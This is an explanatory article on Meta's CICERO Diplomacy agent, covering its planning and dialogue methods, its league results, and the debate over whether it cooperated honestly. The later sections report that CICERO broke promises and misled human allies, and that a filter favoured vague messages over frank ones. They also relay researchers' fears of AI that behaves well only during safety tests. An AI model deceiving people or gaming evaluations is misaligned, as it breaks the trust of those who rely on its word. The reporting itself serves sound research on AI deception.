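# Meta's CICERO Diplomacy agent and what it showed about cooperation between AI and people

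## Diplomacy and the 2020 cooperative AI problem list

CICERO is an AI agent that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move armies and fleets across a map of Europe. Meta researchers built it and entered it anonymously in an online league in 2022, where it scored more than double the average of the human players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Science*, December 2022) presented it as the first AI agent to play the game at a human level.

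Diplomacy rewards players who can win one another's trust. Bakhtin and colleagues, who built CICERO, wrote that it not only scored well but also cooperated effectively with people while staying "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Other researchers dispute this. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between CICERO and human players. They confirmed that it wins nearly every time, even against top players, but they found it less persuasive than people and attributed its victories to strategy. Some critics point to its broken promises. Others doubt that a program that negotiates in order to win counts as cooperation research at all. Much of this argument depends on how Diplomacy works and on what AI researchers meant by "cooperation" in the years just before CICERO appeared.

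### How the game works

Allan Calhamer designed Diplomacy in the 1950s. Each player runs one of seven European powers just before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, of which 34 are supply centers. Each center supports one army or fleet for the power that controls it. Russia starts with four centers and every other power with three, which leaves twelve unowned at the start. A player who reaches 18 centers, a majority, wins outright. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the only element of chance is the draw that assigns the powers.

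Every game year has a spring turn and a fall turn, and both begin with negotiation, in which players may discuss anything. In person, they talk privately in twos and threes, while online they send private messages to one other player at a time. The published rules allow 30 minutes of negotiation before the first turn and 15 before each later one, whereas CICERO's league allowed five. Each player then secretly writes one order for each unit, and everyone reveals their orders at the same time. Agreements are not binding, even if they are written. Game theorists call messages that players can send without penalty or commitment "cheap talk", and DeepMind (2022), Google's AI laboratory, applied the term to Diplomacy in research on its own agents for the game. Players call this version of the game full-press Diplomacy, while in the no-press variant they may not talk.

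Talk matters because of how combat works. All units have the same strength, and only one can occupy a province at a time. Suppose Germany orders its army in Berlin into Silesia, an empty German province on the Russian border, and Russia orders its army in Warsaw there on the same turn. Because the armies are equally strong, neither moves and Silesia stays empty, and the same thing would happen each time they repeated those orders.

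Suppose Austria has an army in Bohemia, which also borders Silesia. Instead of moving, that army can be given a support order, which adds its strength to another player's move.

| Austria's order to its army in Bohemia | German strength | Russian strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1 | 1 | Neither army moves |
| Support Berlin to Silesia | 2 | 1 | The German army enters Silesia |
| Support Warsaw to Silesia | 1 | 2 | The Russian army enters Silesia |

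Germany cannot get into Silesia with one army alone. It needs support from a second unit of its own, if it has one to spare, or from Austria. A deal with Austria has to be precise, because a support order works only if it matches the move that the other player makes. If Austria supports a move from Berlin to Silesia and Germany marches into Prussia instead, the support lapses. Germany would also like to keep the deal secret from Russia, because an attack on the Austrian army in Bohemia from any province except Silesia cancels the support, even if the attack fails. Austria can also promise its support to both Germany and Russia, and neither will know which promise was good until all the orders are revealed.

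Players can do some of this without words, since a support order is a visible favor that the other side may return. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) described an agent for the no-press game that ranked in the top 2% of human players on a popular Diplomacy website. The researchers worked at Meta, then called Facebook, and several went on to build CICERO. Meta's researchers thus had a very strong agent that played without messages two years before CICERO, which makes it harder to tell how much CICERO's conversation added.

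### Scoring, and why rivals have something to talk about

Outright wins are uncommon. Most games end when the survivors agree to stop or when a fixed date arrives, and *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) gives the end of 1908, the eighth game year, as the limit in CICERO's games. A scoring system then divides the points. CICERO's league used sum-of-squares scoring, in which a player's share is the square of that player's centers divided by the sum of everyone's squares:

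score of player *i* = C*ᵢ*² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²)

If a game ends with holdings of 10, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 centers, the squares of those numbers add up to 230, so the leader gets 10²/230, or 43% of the points, for 29% of the centers. The seven shares always add up to 100%, so an average player scores one seventh, about 14.3% (0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1), and researchers measure Diplomacy agents against that figure. If a player reaches 18 centers, that player gets all the points and the other six get none.

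Diplomacy is a zero-sum game because one player's gain always comes out of the others' shares, but players can still have a reason to help each other. To see why, suppose that seven powers have the holdings above and England takes Holland from Germany with the support of a French army in Belgium.

| Power | Centers before | Score before | Centers after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 10 | 43.5% | 9 | 36.2% |
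| France | 8 | 27.8% | 8 | 28.6% |
| England | 6 | 15.7% | 7 | 21.9% |
| Turkey | 4 | 7.0% | 4 | 7.1% |
| Italy | 3 | 3.9% | 3 | 4.0% |
| Russia | 2 | 1.7% | 2 | 1.8% |
| Austria | 1 | 0.4% | 1 | 0.4% |

England gains six points. France captures nothing but still comes out slightly ahead, because the sum of the squares falls from 230 to 224. If England supported France into Holland instead, France would end with 35.5% and England with 15.8%. Both countries gain from either deal at Germany's expense, but they prefer different ones.

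France might also be tempted to promise the support and then use the turn to seize a center from England, which would give France 34.3% and cut England to 10.6%. If the game ended there, France would score almost six percentage points more than if it had kept the promise. The harm to France comes later, when England looks for another ally or Germany, which still has ten centers, advances toward 18. In a game with a known final turn, a promise broken on that turn has no such consequences.

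Diplomacy is a mixed-motive game, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) place such games between pure common interest and pure conflict. They point out that pure conflict is almost entirely confined to two-player games, because with three or more players, typically at least one pair can gain by working together, if only against another player. Diplomacy has seven players, and so 21 pairs of players. Gray and colleagues describe cooperation in it as "almost essential" to victory, even though only one player can win.

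Chess and Go are games of pure conflict, in which whatever helps one player hurts the other. Talk has no value in them because, as Dafoe and colleagues put it, a player should not want to hear any message the opponent would want to send. Bakhtin and colleagues also include poker in this group. The same reasoning applies to two-player poker, but it holds less strictly with six players, because several could in principle gang up on one. In a note, the CICERO team suggests only that poker offers few opportunities to cooperate.

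Pure conflict also attracted AI researchers because it is mathematically convenient. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, certain programs that learn through self-play (playing against copies of themselves) will, given enough computing power, settle on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. This guarantee doesn't extend to games in which a player needs allies, because a strategy that works with copies of the program may make no sense to human partners.

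Dafoe and colleagues thought this convenience had skewed the field. They used keywords to sort papers into common interest, mixed motives and conflict, then counted citations. They called this sorting a rough proxy. When machine learning and reinforcement learning papers cited work on interacting agents, around 10 to 15% of those citations went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other research on multi-agent systems.

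### The four headings of the 2020 agenda

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* was a proposal for a new field. Its eight authors, most of them at DeepMind, prepared it for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in December 2020. They defined cooperative AI as research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They kept this apart from AI alignment, the effort to make a machine's goals match the intentions of the person it works for. Cooperative AI takes each party's goals as given and looks for gains that several parties could share. The authors grouped the abilities that this requires under four headings:

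- Understanding: an agent should predict the consequences of its actions and the behavior of others, including the beliefs and wishes behind that behavior.
- Communication: agents need a shared language, and ways to overcome the mistrust and deception that come with conflicting interests.
- Commitment: agents need means of making promises and threats credible, so that nobody profits by backing out of a deal.
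- Institutions: groups need norms, rules or authorities that give each member a reason to cooperate.

Small games show why cooperation takes more than one ability. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters score 1 each if they hunt a stag together, a hunter who goes after the stag alone scores −1.2, and anyone who settles for a hare scores 0. Both may understand these payoffs and still choose the hare for fear that the other will. Communication is enough to solve this problem, because a hunter who says "stag" and is believed has every reason to hunt the stag. It does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player scores half a point more by defecting, whatever the other does. With the agenda's payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, yet both defect unless a player can make a binding offer to cooperate if and only if the other does. Such an offer often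 requires an institution, meaning some outside structure such as a court, a contract or a long relationship.

The struggle over Silesia involves understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Germany has to guess what Russia will order and what Austria wants, then agree on an exact order with Austria in a few minutes of private conversation. After that, it has very little to hold Austria to its word, because the rules provide no courts or enforceable contracts. Reputation can help within a single game, but players in CICERO's league could not see one another's usernames, so a reputation for treachery would not easily carry over to the next. Diplomacy is therefore a demanding test of understanding and communication, and it makes commitment especially hard. It is much less useful for studying institutions, because it has almost none.

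Dafoe and colleagues mentioned no-press Diplomacy in 2020 as one of several games in which moves carry messages. The next year, four of the eight authors, Allan Dafoe, Yoram Bachrach, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel, wrote a short comment for *Nature* with Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they argued that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. They wanted more work on cooperative games, on norms, and on tools that help people act together.

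The *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* connect CICERO to this line of work. They quote the *Nature* comment's observation that real relationships "almost always involve a mixture of common and conflicting interests", and cite it for giving Diplomacy as an example of an environment for studying that kind of cooperation. They contrast the project with the many earlier studies that assumed perfectly cooperative agents under central control. They also compare Diplomacy with Settlers of Catan, a trading game for which other researchers had built negotiating programs, and state that success in Diplomacy depends much more on how persuasive and informative a player's messages are.

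That last statement describes the game, not what any particular agent does to win it. The *Nature* comment's interest in Diplomacy doesn't make the score a measure of cooperation either. Sum-of-squares scoring counts centers, so France's total in 1908 is scored the same whether France reached it by keeping its promise to England or by breaking it.

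## How CICERO chose its moves and wrote its messages

CICERO had two main parts, a planner that chose moves and a language model that wrote messages to fit them. The planner grew out of Meta's work on no-press Diplomacy, where researchers found that an agent could learn to play very well with copies of itself and still be a poor partner for people.

### Why self-play alone failed

The agent was DORA, which Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained entirely through self-play, without records of human games, in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. They first tried it on a two-player variant in which France fights Austria across the whole map. With only two players, the game is purely competitive, so self-play should work. Against top players of the variant, DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and took 73% of the points in 13 games as France, the harder side to play.

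The results were different in the seven-player game, where the researchers put one copy of DORA against six copies of SearchBot, the agent that Gray and colleagues had built on human data in 2020. DORA averaged a score of 11.0%, below the 14.3% that an equal player would get. One SearchBot among six DORAs averaged 1.1%. The researchers then trained DORA again with the same method but a different random starting point. One copy of either version scored only 3% to 8% against six copies of the other.

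The likely explanation is that allies need shared habits. In the fight over Silesia, Germany can move in from Berlin with Austrian support, or Austria can move in from Bohemia with German support. Either plan beats Russia, but only if both allies expect the same one. If each army supports the other, neither moves, and if both try to move in, they block each other. Copies of one program share the habits they happened to develop in training, which an outsider lacks. Language is the extreme case. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that a program that learned to communicate only with copies of itself would almost certainly not arrive at English.

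That 2022 study also tested DORA in a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one program, and the people knew that a program was playing but not which power it held. Four programs played 50 games each.

| Program | Training | Average score | Rank among the 43 participants with at least five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty for departing from human moves | 27% | 1 |
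| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty for some simulated players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Play against six imitators of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors of three or four points are too large to place Diplodocus above the best human players, as the researchers acknowledge, but DORA was 14 points behind. Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which program was which. One wrote that DORA "seemed to pick fights without seeing or soliciting support necessary to win". Another noticed that it attacked too many neighbors at once and didn't allow for their turning against it. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to work with. They disagreed about how cooperative it was, and one who rated Diplodocus-High low for cooperation predicted that its style "will not hold up in press games".

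Copying people has a different weakness. A model that only imitates expert moves plays worse than the experts, and it is also easy to fool once players can talk. Meta's announcement of the agent, *CICERO* (2022), gives the example of an opponent who writes, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" In human games such a message nearly always follows a real agreement, so an imitation model may leave Paris even if that is a blunder. Bakhtin and colleagues measured the effect on a model playing England. It gave a 94% probability to carrying an army across the sea to Norway, the natural move. After Russia thanked England for a nonexistent agreement to send the army to Belgium, the model gave Belgium an 85% probability.

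### A language model that follows a plan

To write CICERO's messages, Bakhtin and colleagues started with a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), already trained on internet text. They trained it further on games from the website webDiplomacy.net, which supplied 125,261 games, 40,408 of them with conversation, for a total of 12.9 million messages. The model learned to predict each message from what its sender could see at the time, such as earlier messages, the board and past orders, along with a rating of the sender's skill from 1 to 5. In CICERO's own games, the researchers always set this rating to 5, which covers roughly the top fifth of players.

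A model with only this training writes believable Diplomacy messages, but nothing connects them to the moves the program is about to make. The researchers made that connection by giving the model one more input, which they called the intent. A message's intent is the set of moves that its sender and recipient would most probably make, on this turn and the next few, if they exchanged no further messages. During a game, the planner could then supply the intent, and the model would write a message to match.

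The archive contained messages and orders but no intents, so the researchers had to infer an intent for each message. The orders that players finally entered are an unreliable guide to intent, because the sender may have been lying or may have changed plans later in the conversation. The researchers therefore trained a separate labelling model to predict orders from a conversation, and they chose its input carefully.

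The archive did not mark which messages were lies, so the researchers looked for probable ones by using a dialogue model to estimate how likely each turn was to be followed by one that opened with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They removed the 5% of turns with the highest estimates from the labelling model's training data. To label a message, they cut off the conversation at that point, so that later changes of plan could not affect the label. They then added an invented line from each player saying, "I've entered those orders," so that the model would predict what would happen if both sides accepted the message's proposal.

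Bakhtin and colleagues checked the labels against 194 messages that they had matched to orders by hand.

| Labelling method (each row adds to the one above) | Labels that contained the right orders |
|---|---|
| Basic model | 77% |
| Start from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversations | 87% |
| Add the two lines of agreement | 93% |
| Drop the 5% of turns that looked most like lies | 97% |

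Most of the improvement came before the researchers removed any lies. The last step added four points, or about eight messages in a test of this size.

The 5% cut also applied only to the labelling model. The dialogue model learned from the whole archive, including the lies, but with labels that mostly matched what the messages said. A false offer of support would be labelled with the support order as its intent, just as an honest one would. The dialogue model thus learned which words go with which plan, whether or not the original player had followed through.

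An example from the CICERO paper shows how the plan controlled the messages. CICERO plays England, and the researchers gave it three different plans for the same board. When the plan was to land an army in Belgium, it asked France, "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" (from Edinburgh to Belgium). When the plan was to land in Norway and also send a fleet into the Barents Sea against Russia, it told Germany about both moves but asked Russia only whether an English army in Norway would be a problem.

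The researchers compared the finished model with two simpler versions. Two expert players from the research team rated messages in 126 positions without knowing which version had written them.

| Information given to the model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
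| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

The intent helped most with consistency, which is what the researchers had designed it for. Even with the intent, the experts judged fewer than four in ten messages notably good by the standard of an average human player.

### From the board to a planned move

At the start of a turn, another imitation model predicted every player's orders from the board and from CICERO's conversations. Other people's messages could change CICERO's moves through these predictions, called the anchor policy. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, CICERO plays France, is stuck in a fight with England and has just proposed a truce. If England replies that it will leave the English Channel, CICERO predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea. CICERO then pulls back its own fleet and starts to move its armies away from the coast. If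 England replies that it can't trust France, CICERO predicts an English attack about 90% of the time, keeps its armies on the coast and attacks Edinburgh.

In a third version, England offers to leave the Channel if CICERO takes its armies out of Kiel and Holland. A pure imitation model might well have accepted. CICERO pulled back its fleet but kept its armies in place, because its planner calculated that moving them would expose it too much. CICERO had no separate test for lies. In effect, it evaluated any move by whether people who had held the same conversation would usually make it and whether it would benefit CICERO.

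The planning algorithm that combined them is piKL, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced for the no-press game. It assumes that every player wants a high score but also tends to play as people usually do. For each player it looks for the probabilities π over possible moves that maximize

utility = expected score − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

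Here τ is the anchor policy. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(π ‖ τ) = sum over all moves *a* of π(*a*) × ln(π(*a*) / τ(*a*))

The divergence is zero if the player follows the anchor exactly, and it grows as the player puts more weight on moves that the anchor makes unlikely. The number λ sets the price of departing from the anchor. With Q(*a*) for the score that a player can expect from move *a*, the best probabilities have a simple form:

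π(*a*) is proportional to τ(*a*) × exp(Q(*a*) / λ)

Suppose a player can either hold or attack. The anchor gives an 80% probability to holding and 20% to attacking, but the expected score is 0.14 for holding and 0.18 for attacking. The formula multiplies the odds of attacking, which start at one to four, by exp(0.04 / λ).

| λ | Predicted chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 27% |
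| 0.03 | 49% |
| 0.01 | 93% |
| 0.003 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.001 | Nearly 100% |

At λ = 0.03, a player who followed the anchor would expect 0.148 and incur no penalty. One who always attacked would expect 0.18, or 0.132 after a penalty of 0.048. The best result is 0.153, which comes from attacking 49% of the time, for an expected 0.159 less a penalty of 0.006. The larger λ is, the more closely a player follows the anchor rather than choosing the moves with the highest expected score.

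In a real turn, a move's score depends on what the other players do, so the algorithm works in rounds. In each round it calculates the expected score of every move against the current predictions for the other players, applies the formula, and averages the result into its earlier predictions. A player may have more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in one turn, so CICERO worked from a shortlist of 35 per player.

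In no-press games, Jacob and colleagues found that a planner with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitators. DORA's top-ranked order matched the human one only 29.1% of the time. With λ = 0.001, the planner scored somewhat higher than a version with no anchor and also predicted people better, so in this game a light pull toward human habits did not weaken its play.

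Real opponents differ in how closely they stick to habit, and the planner had no way to identify which kind it faced, so CICERO used a spread of λ values instead of a single one, as Diplodocus had. In every round it drew each player's λ at random from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and close to those in the table. If the scores stayed fixed as in the example, the predicted chance of an attack would average about 65% across these values. The researchers raised all the values in positions where the outcome was especially uncertain, reasoning that people then pay less attention to small differences. They also multiplied the values by ten on the first turn so that CICERO would vary its openings as people do.

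### Private conversations and hidden deals

In full-press Diplomacy, CICERO had to account for private conversations, which Diplodocus had never faced. If CICERO, playing Italy, talked to Austria about moving to Venice, France would not have heard it, so a good prediction of France's orders should not assume that it had. CICERO therefore ran the algorithm separately with each of the other six players, for 256 rounds each time, using only its conversation with that player. A model that ignored conversation and needed less compute predicted the moves of the remaining five.

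Predicting each of the other six players' orders separately misses the deals they make among themselves. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of Germany privately promising to support a French move into either the Ruhr or Munich. CICERO cannot predict which, but it can predict with fair confidence that the French move and the German support will match. If both destinations were equally likely for each country and CICERO treated the two choices as independent, the orders would fail to match half the time. To correct for this, CICERO sampled 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders and weighted them using a model that had learned which orders tend to go together. If that model gave a match a 90% probability, each matching combination would get a weight of 1.8 and each mismatched one a weight of 0.2.

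CICERO then picked its own orders. It chose the move with the highest value of

expected score + 0.003 × ln τ(*a*)

where τ(*a*) is again the probability that the anchor gives to the move. With so small a multiplier, the anchor does little more than settle close calls. Suppose that, after a conversation, the anchor makes one move 99 times as probable as another. The advantage is 0.003 × ln 99, or about 0.014, before the adjustment for uncertain positions. CICERO would still choose the improbable move if it expected to gain more than 1.4% of the game's points by it, which left it room to break a promise.

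The researchers used larger values of λ to predict other players' moves, so that conversation would strongly shape what CICERO expected of its allies. They used a small value for CICERO itself, so that it could depart from the usual human move when that move was poor.

All of this depended on estimates of expected score from another model. Human games alone were not enough to train that model, because the archive contained only about 100,000 final results, and a game's result is very weak evidence about any one position in the middle of it. Self-play could supply far more positions but risked producing another agent like DORA. The researchers therefore used a version of piKL during self-play to keep the simulated players close to human habits.

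The simulated players did not exchange messages, because simulating all those conversations would have taken an enormous amount of computation. To make up for this, the researchers used human orders, anchoring the self-play to a model of all seven players' orders taken together. If French and German orders tend to match in games where people talk, they tend to match in the simulation too. As the researchers had hoped, this helped when opponents coordinated. Against six coordinated imitators, a planner with this value model scored 55%, compared with 47% for one that used the Diplodocus training method. Among agents that acted independently, it scored 22% and the Diplodocus-trained planner scored 26%.

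The value model received the board and recent orders but no messages, so its estimates could reflect an attack on a neighbor but not the fact that the attack had broken a promise.

### From the planned move to a message

To write to another player, CICERO needed an intent that specified moves for itself and the recipient. For itself, it always used the move it currently planned to make. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this made CICERO as honest as possible and helped it coordinate. However, CICERO might tell its victims about an attack. Its messages could also be odd, because people rarely announce an attack, so the language model had few examples to learn from.

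To choose the recipient's moves, CICERO first removed the implausible ones, keeping only moves at least a tenth as probable as the recipient's most likely move. A move had to meet this threshold both in the planner's prediction and in that of another imitation model, which predicted what people would propose at this point in the conversation. CICERO then chose the remaining move with the highest expected score for itself.

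Suppose CICERO is playing Germany, plans to move its army from Berlin to Silesia, and is about to write to Austria, which has an army in Bohemia.

| Austria's order to its army in Bohemia | Predicted probability | CICERO's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 60% | 0.15 |
| Support Warsaw to Silesia | 25% | 0.14 |
| Support Berlin to Silesia | 12% | 0.18 |
| Withdraw to Vienna | 3% | 0.19 |

The cutoff is 6%, a tenth of the probability of holding. Withdrawing to Vienna would be best for CICERO, but its probability is below the cutoff. If the other three are also plausible under the imitation model, CICERO will ask Austria to support Berlin to Silesia.

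The CICERO paper describes this process as planning how players can coordinate "to their mutual benefit". Austria's benefit matters only at the first stage, where it makes a move more likely to pass the cutoff. If several moves pass, CICERO chooses among them based on its own score.

An intent also covered later turns, but an imitation model, not the planner, predicted those moves. This was partly to save time and partly because the researchers thought that careful planning mattered less when the future was so uncertain. CICERO's proposals for next year were therefore the kind people tend to make in that situation. In one test game, CICERO played Austria, and a member of the team playing Italy asked about the long term. CICERO recommended the "lepanto", a seaborne attack on Turkey, as "really really strong". The researchers present this as an example of building an alliance by discussing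 longer-term strategy. It is good advice by human players' standards, but CICERO's planner had not tested it. The researchers list among the system's limits that CICERO considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and had no model of how its messages might affect a relationship over a whole game.

For the first message to a player, when there was no conversation to continue, the researchers added two messages by expert players to the model's input as examples of style. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, raters preferred the messages written with these examples 73% of the time.

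### The filters

CICERO sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games, about 132 per game, and a single absurd one could lose it an ally. Its language model made frequent mistakes, such as contradicting itself, miscounting armies and describing moves that had never happened, so CICERO generated several candidate messages and rejected many of them.

The largest filter screened for nonsense. Bakhtin and colleagues trained 16 classifiers to tell real human messages from faulty ones, which they mass-produced. Some faulty messages named the wrong country or province. For others, the researchers blanked out half the words and had a weaker model fill the gaps without seeing the board. They made separate sets of faulty messages for numbers, for negations such as "can't", and for explanations that begin with "because", since the dialogue model was bad at all three. If any classifier rated a message likely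 enough to be faulty, CICERO discarded it.

In live games this filter blocked 53% of the messages it examined, including some that made sense. The researchers tuned the classifiers on 1,448 messages, 348 of which experts had marked as nonsense. The chosen settings caught 90% of the nonsense but flagged 63% of all the messages, so about two-thirds of the flagged messages made sense. The researchers accepted this because CICERO could write another message. Their main worry was that only bland messages such as "ok" would get through. In their test the median length fell by 7%, but by less than 2% among messages of at least 30 characters. On a separate set of 362 messages, the filter caught 83% of the nonsense.

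Another filter looked for messages that contradicted the intent. CICERO estimated the probability of its own planned move twice, once from the existing conversation and once as if it had already sent the new message. If the message made that move noticeably less likely, CICERO discarded it. In a test set of 1,013 messages, 20 were real contradictions. The filter caught 13 of those (65%) but also blocked 24% of the other messages. In live games it blocked about 19% of messages. An expert who reviewed five self-play games found that most of the blocked messages were not clear contradictions, but that the conversation improved without them. The filter compared a message only with CICERO's plan at the time of writing, so it did not stop CICERO from changing the plan later.

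The last of the three main filters estimated how a message would affect CICERO's score. A Diplomacy player who truthfully announces an attack lets the target counter it, just as a rock-paper-scissors player who truthfully announces "rock" will lose. For each of eight candidate messages, CICERO ran its planning algorithm to predict how the recipient would respond, then calculated the expected score of its planned move against that response. If the expected scores of the best and worst candidates differed by at least 0.007, or by a factor of 1.1, it discarded the bottom three and chose at random among the rest. The researchers set these limits so that the filter would act about 15% of the time.

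Across 127 situations, experts who had a preference chose the message the filter accepted over the one it rejected 62% of the time, which is better than chance but far from a reliable guide to what to reveal. The filter also limited the honesty CICERO gained by basing its messages on its real plan. A frank warning to the victim of an attack would match CICERO's intent but probably lower its expected score, so a vague or unrelated message was more likely to pass.

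Simpler rules removed verbatim repeats, strings of very short messages, insults and mentions of things the model could not know about, such as time zones or a previous game. These rules caught about 15% of a sample of 1,330 raw messages, mostly for being short. Some errors still got through. In another test game CICERO, playing Austria, asked whether Italy could move an army into Venice. It later told Italy that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice", and Italy pointed out that CICERO had suggested the move.

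### Timing and the final orders

CICERO also had to decide when to write. The researchers trained a model on the timing of human messages, but found that it would have kept CICERO too quiet. The top 5% of players on the website sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average. The researchers therefore had CICERO try to write to every player at the start of each turn in the first two years. After that, it tried to write to anyone with whom its plan involved support or a joint attack.

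The five-minute limit made speed a problem because CICERO took 10 to 30 seconds to write each message. In the league games, each of CICERO's six conversations ran on its own machine, and a seventh kept its orders up to date. CICERO recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message. When negotiation ended, it entered the orders from its latest plan, which could differ from the plan behind a message it had sent a minute earlier.

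## Four views of what CICERO showed

CICERO's makers saw a program that dealt honestly with people and won. Others saw a skilled liar, a poor communicator with excellent tactics, or a project that nobody should have started.

### A breakthrough for cooperative AI

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the most confident verdict. Meta quotes him on the project's website as calling an agent that plays Diplomacy at a human level "a true breakthrough for cooperative AI".

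The case for this view starts with CICERO's results. In the online league, it averaged 25.8% of the points over 40 games, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games, and it won an eight-game tournament with 21 entrants. Bakhtin and colleagues report that no message during the games suggested that a player thought CICERO was a program, though one person voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game.

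Meta treated these results as evidence of cooperation because, as its announcement put it, Diplomacy is "a game about people rather than pieces", in which an agent that cannot build relationships won't find partners. Meta also wrote that people "often favored working with CICERO over other human participants", but it gave no figures for this preference.

Bakhtin and colleagues offer a test game as an example of persuasion that served both sides. CICERO, playing France, and a member of the research team, playing Turkey, both wanted the supply center of Tunis. CICERO told Turkey to take Serbia and Rome instead, and Turkey answered that those were impossible targets. CICERO then explained that Turkey could move a fleet from Greece to the Ionian Sea and on to the Tyrrhenian Sea, and take Rome in the autumn. Turkey replied, "hm, you're right."

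The result was surprising because CICERO had reportedly achieved it while being "largely honest and helpful" in a game famous for betrayal. Some of the best human players were less surprised. In a magazine interview quoted in the online discussion *Meta AI announces Cicero*, the three-time world champion Andrew Goff, who worked on CICERO, said that lying in Diplomacy usually backfires because a player exposed as a traitor struggles to find good allies. Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, agreed, saying, "If you're not trustworthy, then nobody's going to want to work with you." The commenter who quoted them pointed out that reputations follow players from one tournament to the next, whereas CICERO's opponents were anonymous. Meta still made honesty part of its public case, with a page of gameplay videos in which Goff and a colleague discuss CICERO's strength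 "through its use of honesty".

Researchers outside the company also praised the work. Yoram Bachrach of DeepMind, who co-wrote the 2020 cooperative AI agenda, called the results "spectacular" in *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), a news article on the website of the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies. He was particularly excited because he considered Diplomacy an exceptional environment for studying cooperative AI. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, wrote of a "scientific breakthrough" in The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy*, but warned that CICERO was not superhuman, unlike the best Go programs.

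Meta hoped for uses well beyond the game, including assistants that could teach someone a new skill over a long conversation and agents that could negotiate on a person's behalf. It described Diplomacy as a "safe sandbox" for research on how people and AI interact. It also acknowledged two open problems: how to make a language model follow particular intentions reliably, and how to decide what those intentions should be.

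### A warning about deception

Peter Park, one of CICERO's best-known critics, doubted from the start that it was as honest as claimed. He told Courthouse News that it seemed "very suspicious" for a program to finish in the top 10% of a Diplomacy league and also be largely honest. He and Simon Goldstein, Aidan O'Gara, Michael Chen and Dan Hendrycks went through the game records that Meta had released. They published their conclusions in *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of AI systems that mislead people. The journal *Patterns* published the final version as *AI deception* (2024).

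Their argument depends on defining deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal other than truth. The system does not need beliefs or desires of its own. They ask whether people would call the same pattern of behavior deceptive in a human. Under this definition, CICERO deceived people if it regularly led them to rely on promises that it then broke in order to win, even if it based each message on its plan at the time.

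Park and colleagues also hold that an honest commitment must be sincere when the player makes it, and that the player must then keep it. They concluded from the transcripts that CICERO had failed on both counts, because it offered England protection after planning with Germany to attack England, and it abandoned agreements that no longer helped it. They called it an "expert liar". In *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, members of the team described it as "perhaps the most disturbing example of a deceptive AI".

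CICERO disturbed Park and colleagues more than other deceptive programs because Meta had tried to prevent deception, by filtering probable lies out of some of the training data and tying messages to planned moves. In their survey, they also attribute to Meta the claim that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. They concluded that people can set out to build an honest system and still end up with a deceptive one.

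Park and colleagues placed CICERO alongside other programs that had learned to mislead because it helped them reach their goals. DeepMind's AlphaStar sent troops on feints in the video game StarCraft II. An earlier Meta program for bargaining over items learned to feign interest in ones that had no value to it, so that it could later concede them. Park and colleagues feared that the same tendency would appear where more was at stake, leading to fraud, election tampering, and systems that might behave well during a safety test just to pass it. They wanted regulators to treat AI systems capable of deception as high-risk and laws to require that such systems be clearly distinguishable from people.

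Meta replied that CICERO was purely a research project and that its researchers had trained the models only to play Diplomacy. This addresses the fear that CICERO might do harm outside the game, but not the charge that it deceived the people it played with.

### A strong tactician with weak communication

In the week of the announcement, Jonathan Gratch, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who studies negotiating programs, questioned how much the dialogue, as opposed to the planning, had contributed to CICERO's success, according to USC ICT's article. He found the work "impressive" and "important" but noted that experts had rated about a tenth of CICERO's messages as inconsistent with its plan or with the state of the game. "That suggests it's saying a lot of crap," he said. The experts had rated messages before CICERO's filters removed some of them, so the messages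 that players received were probably better.

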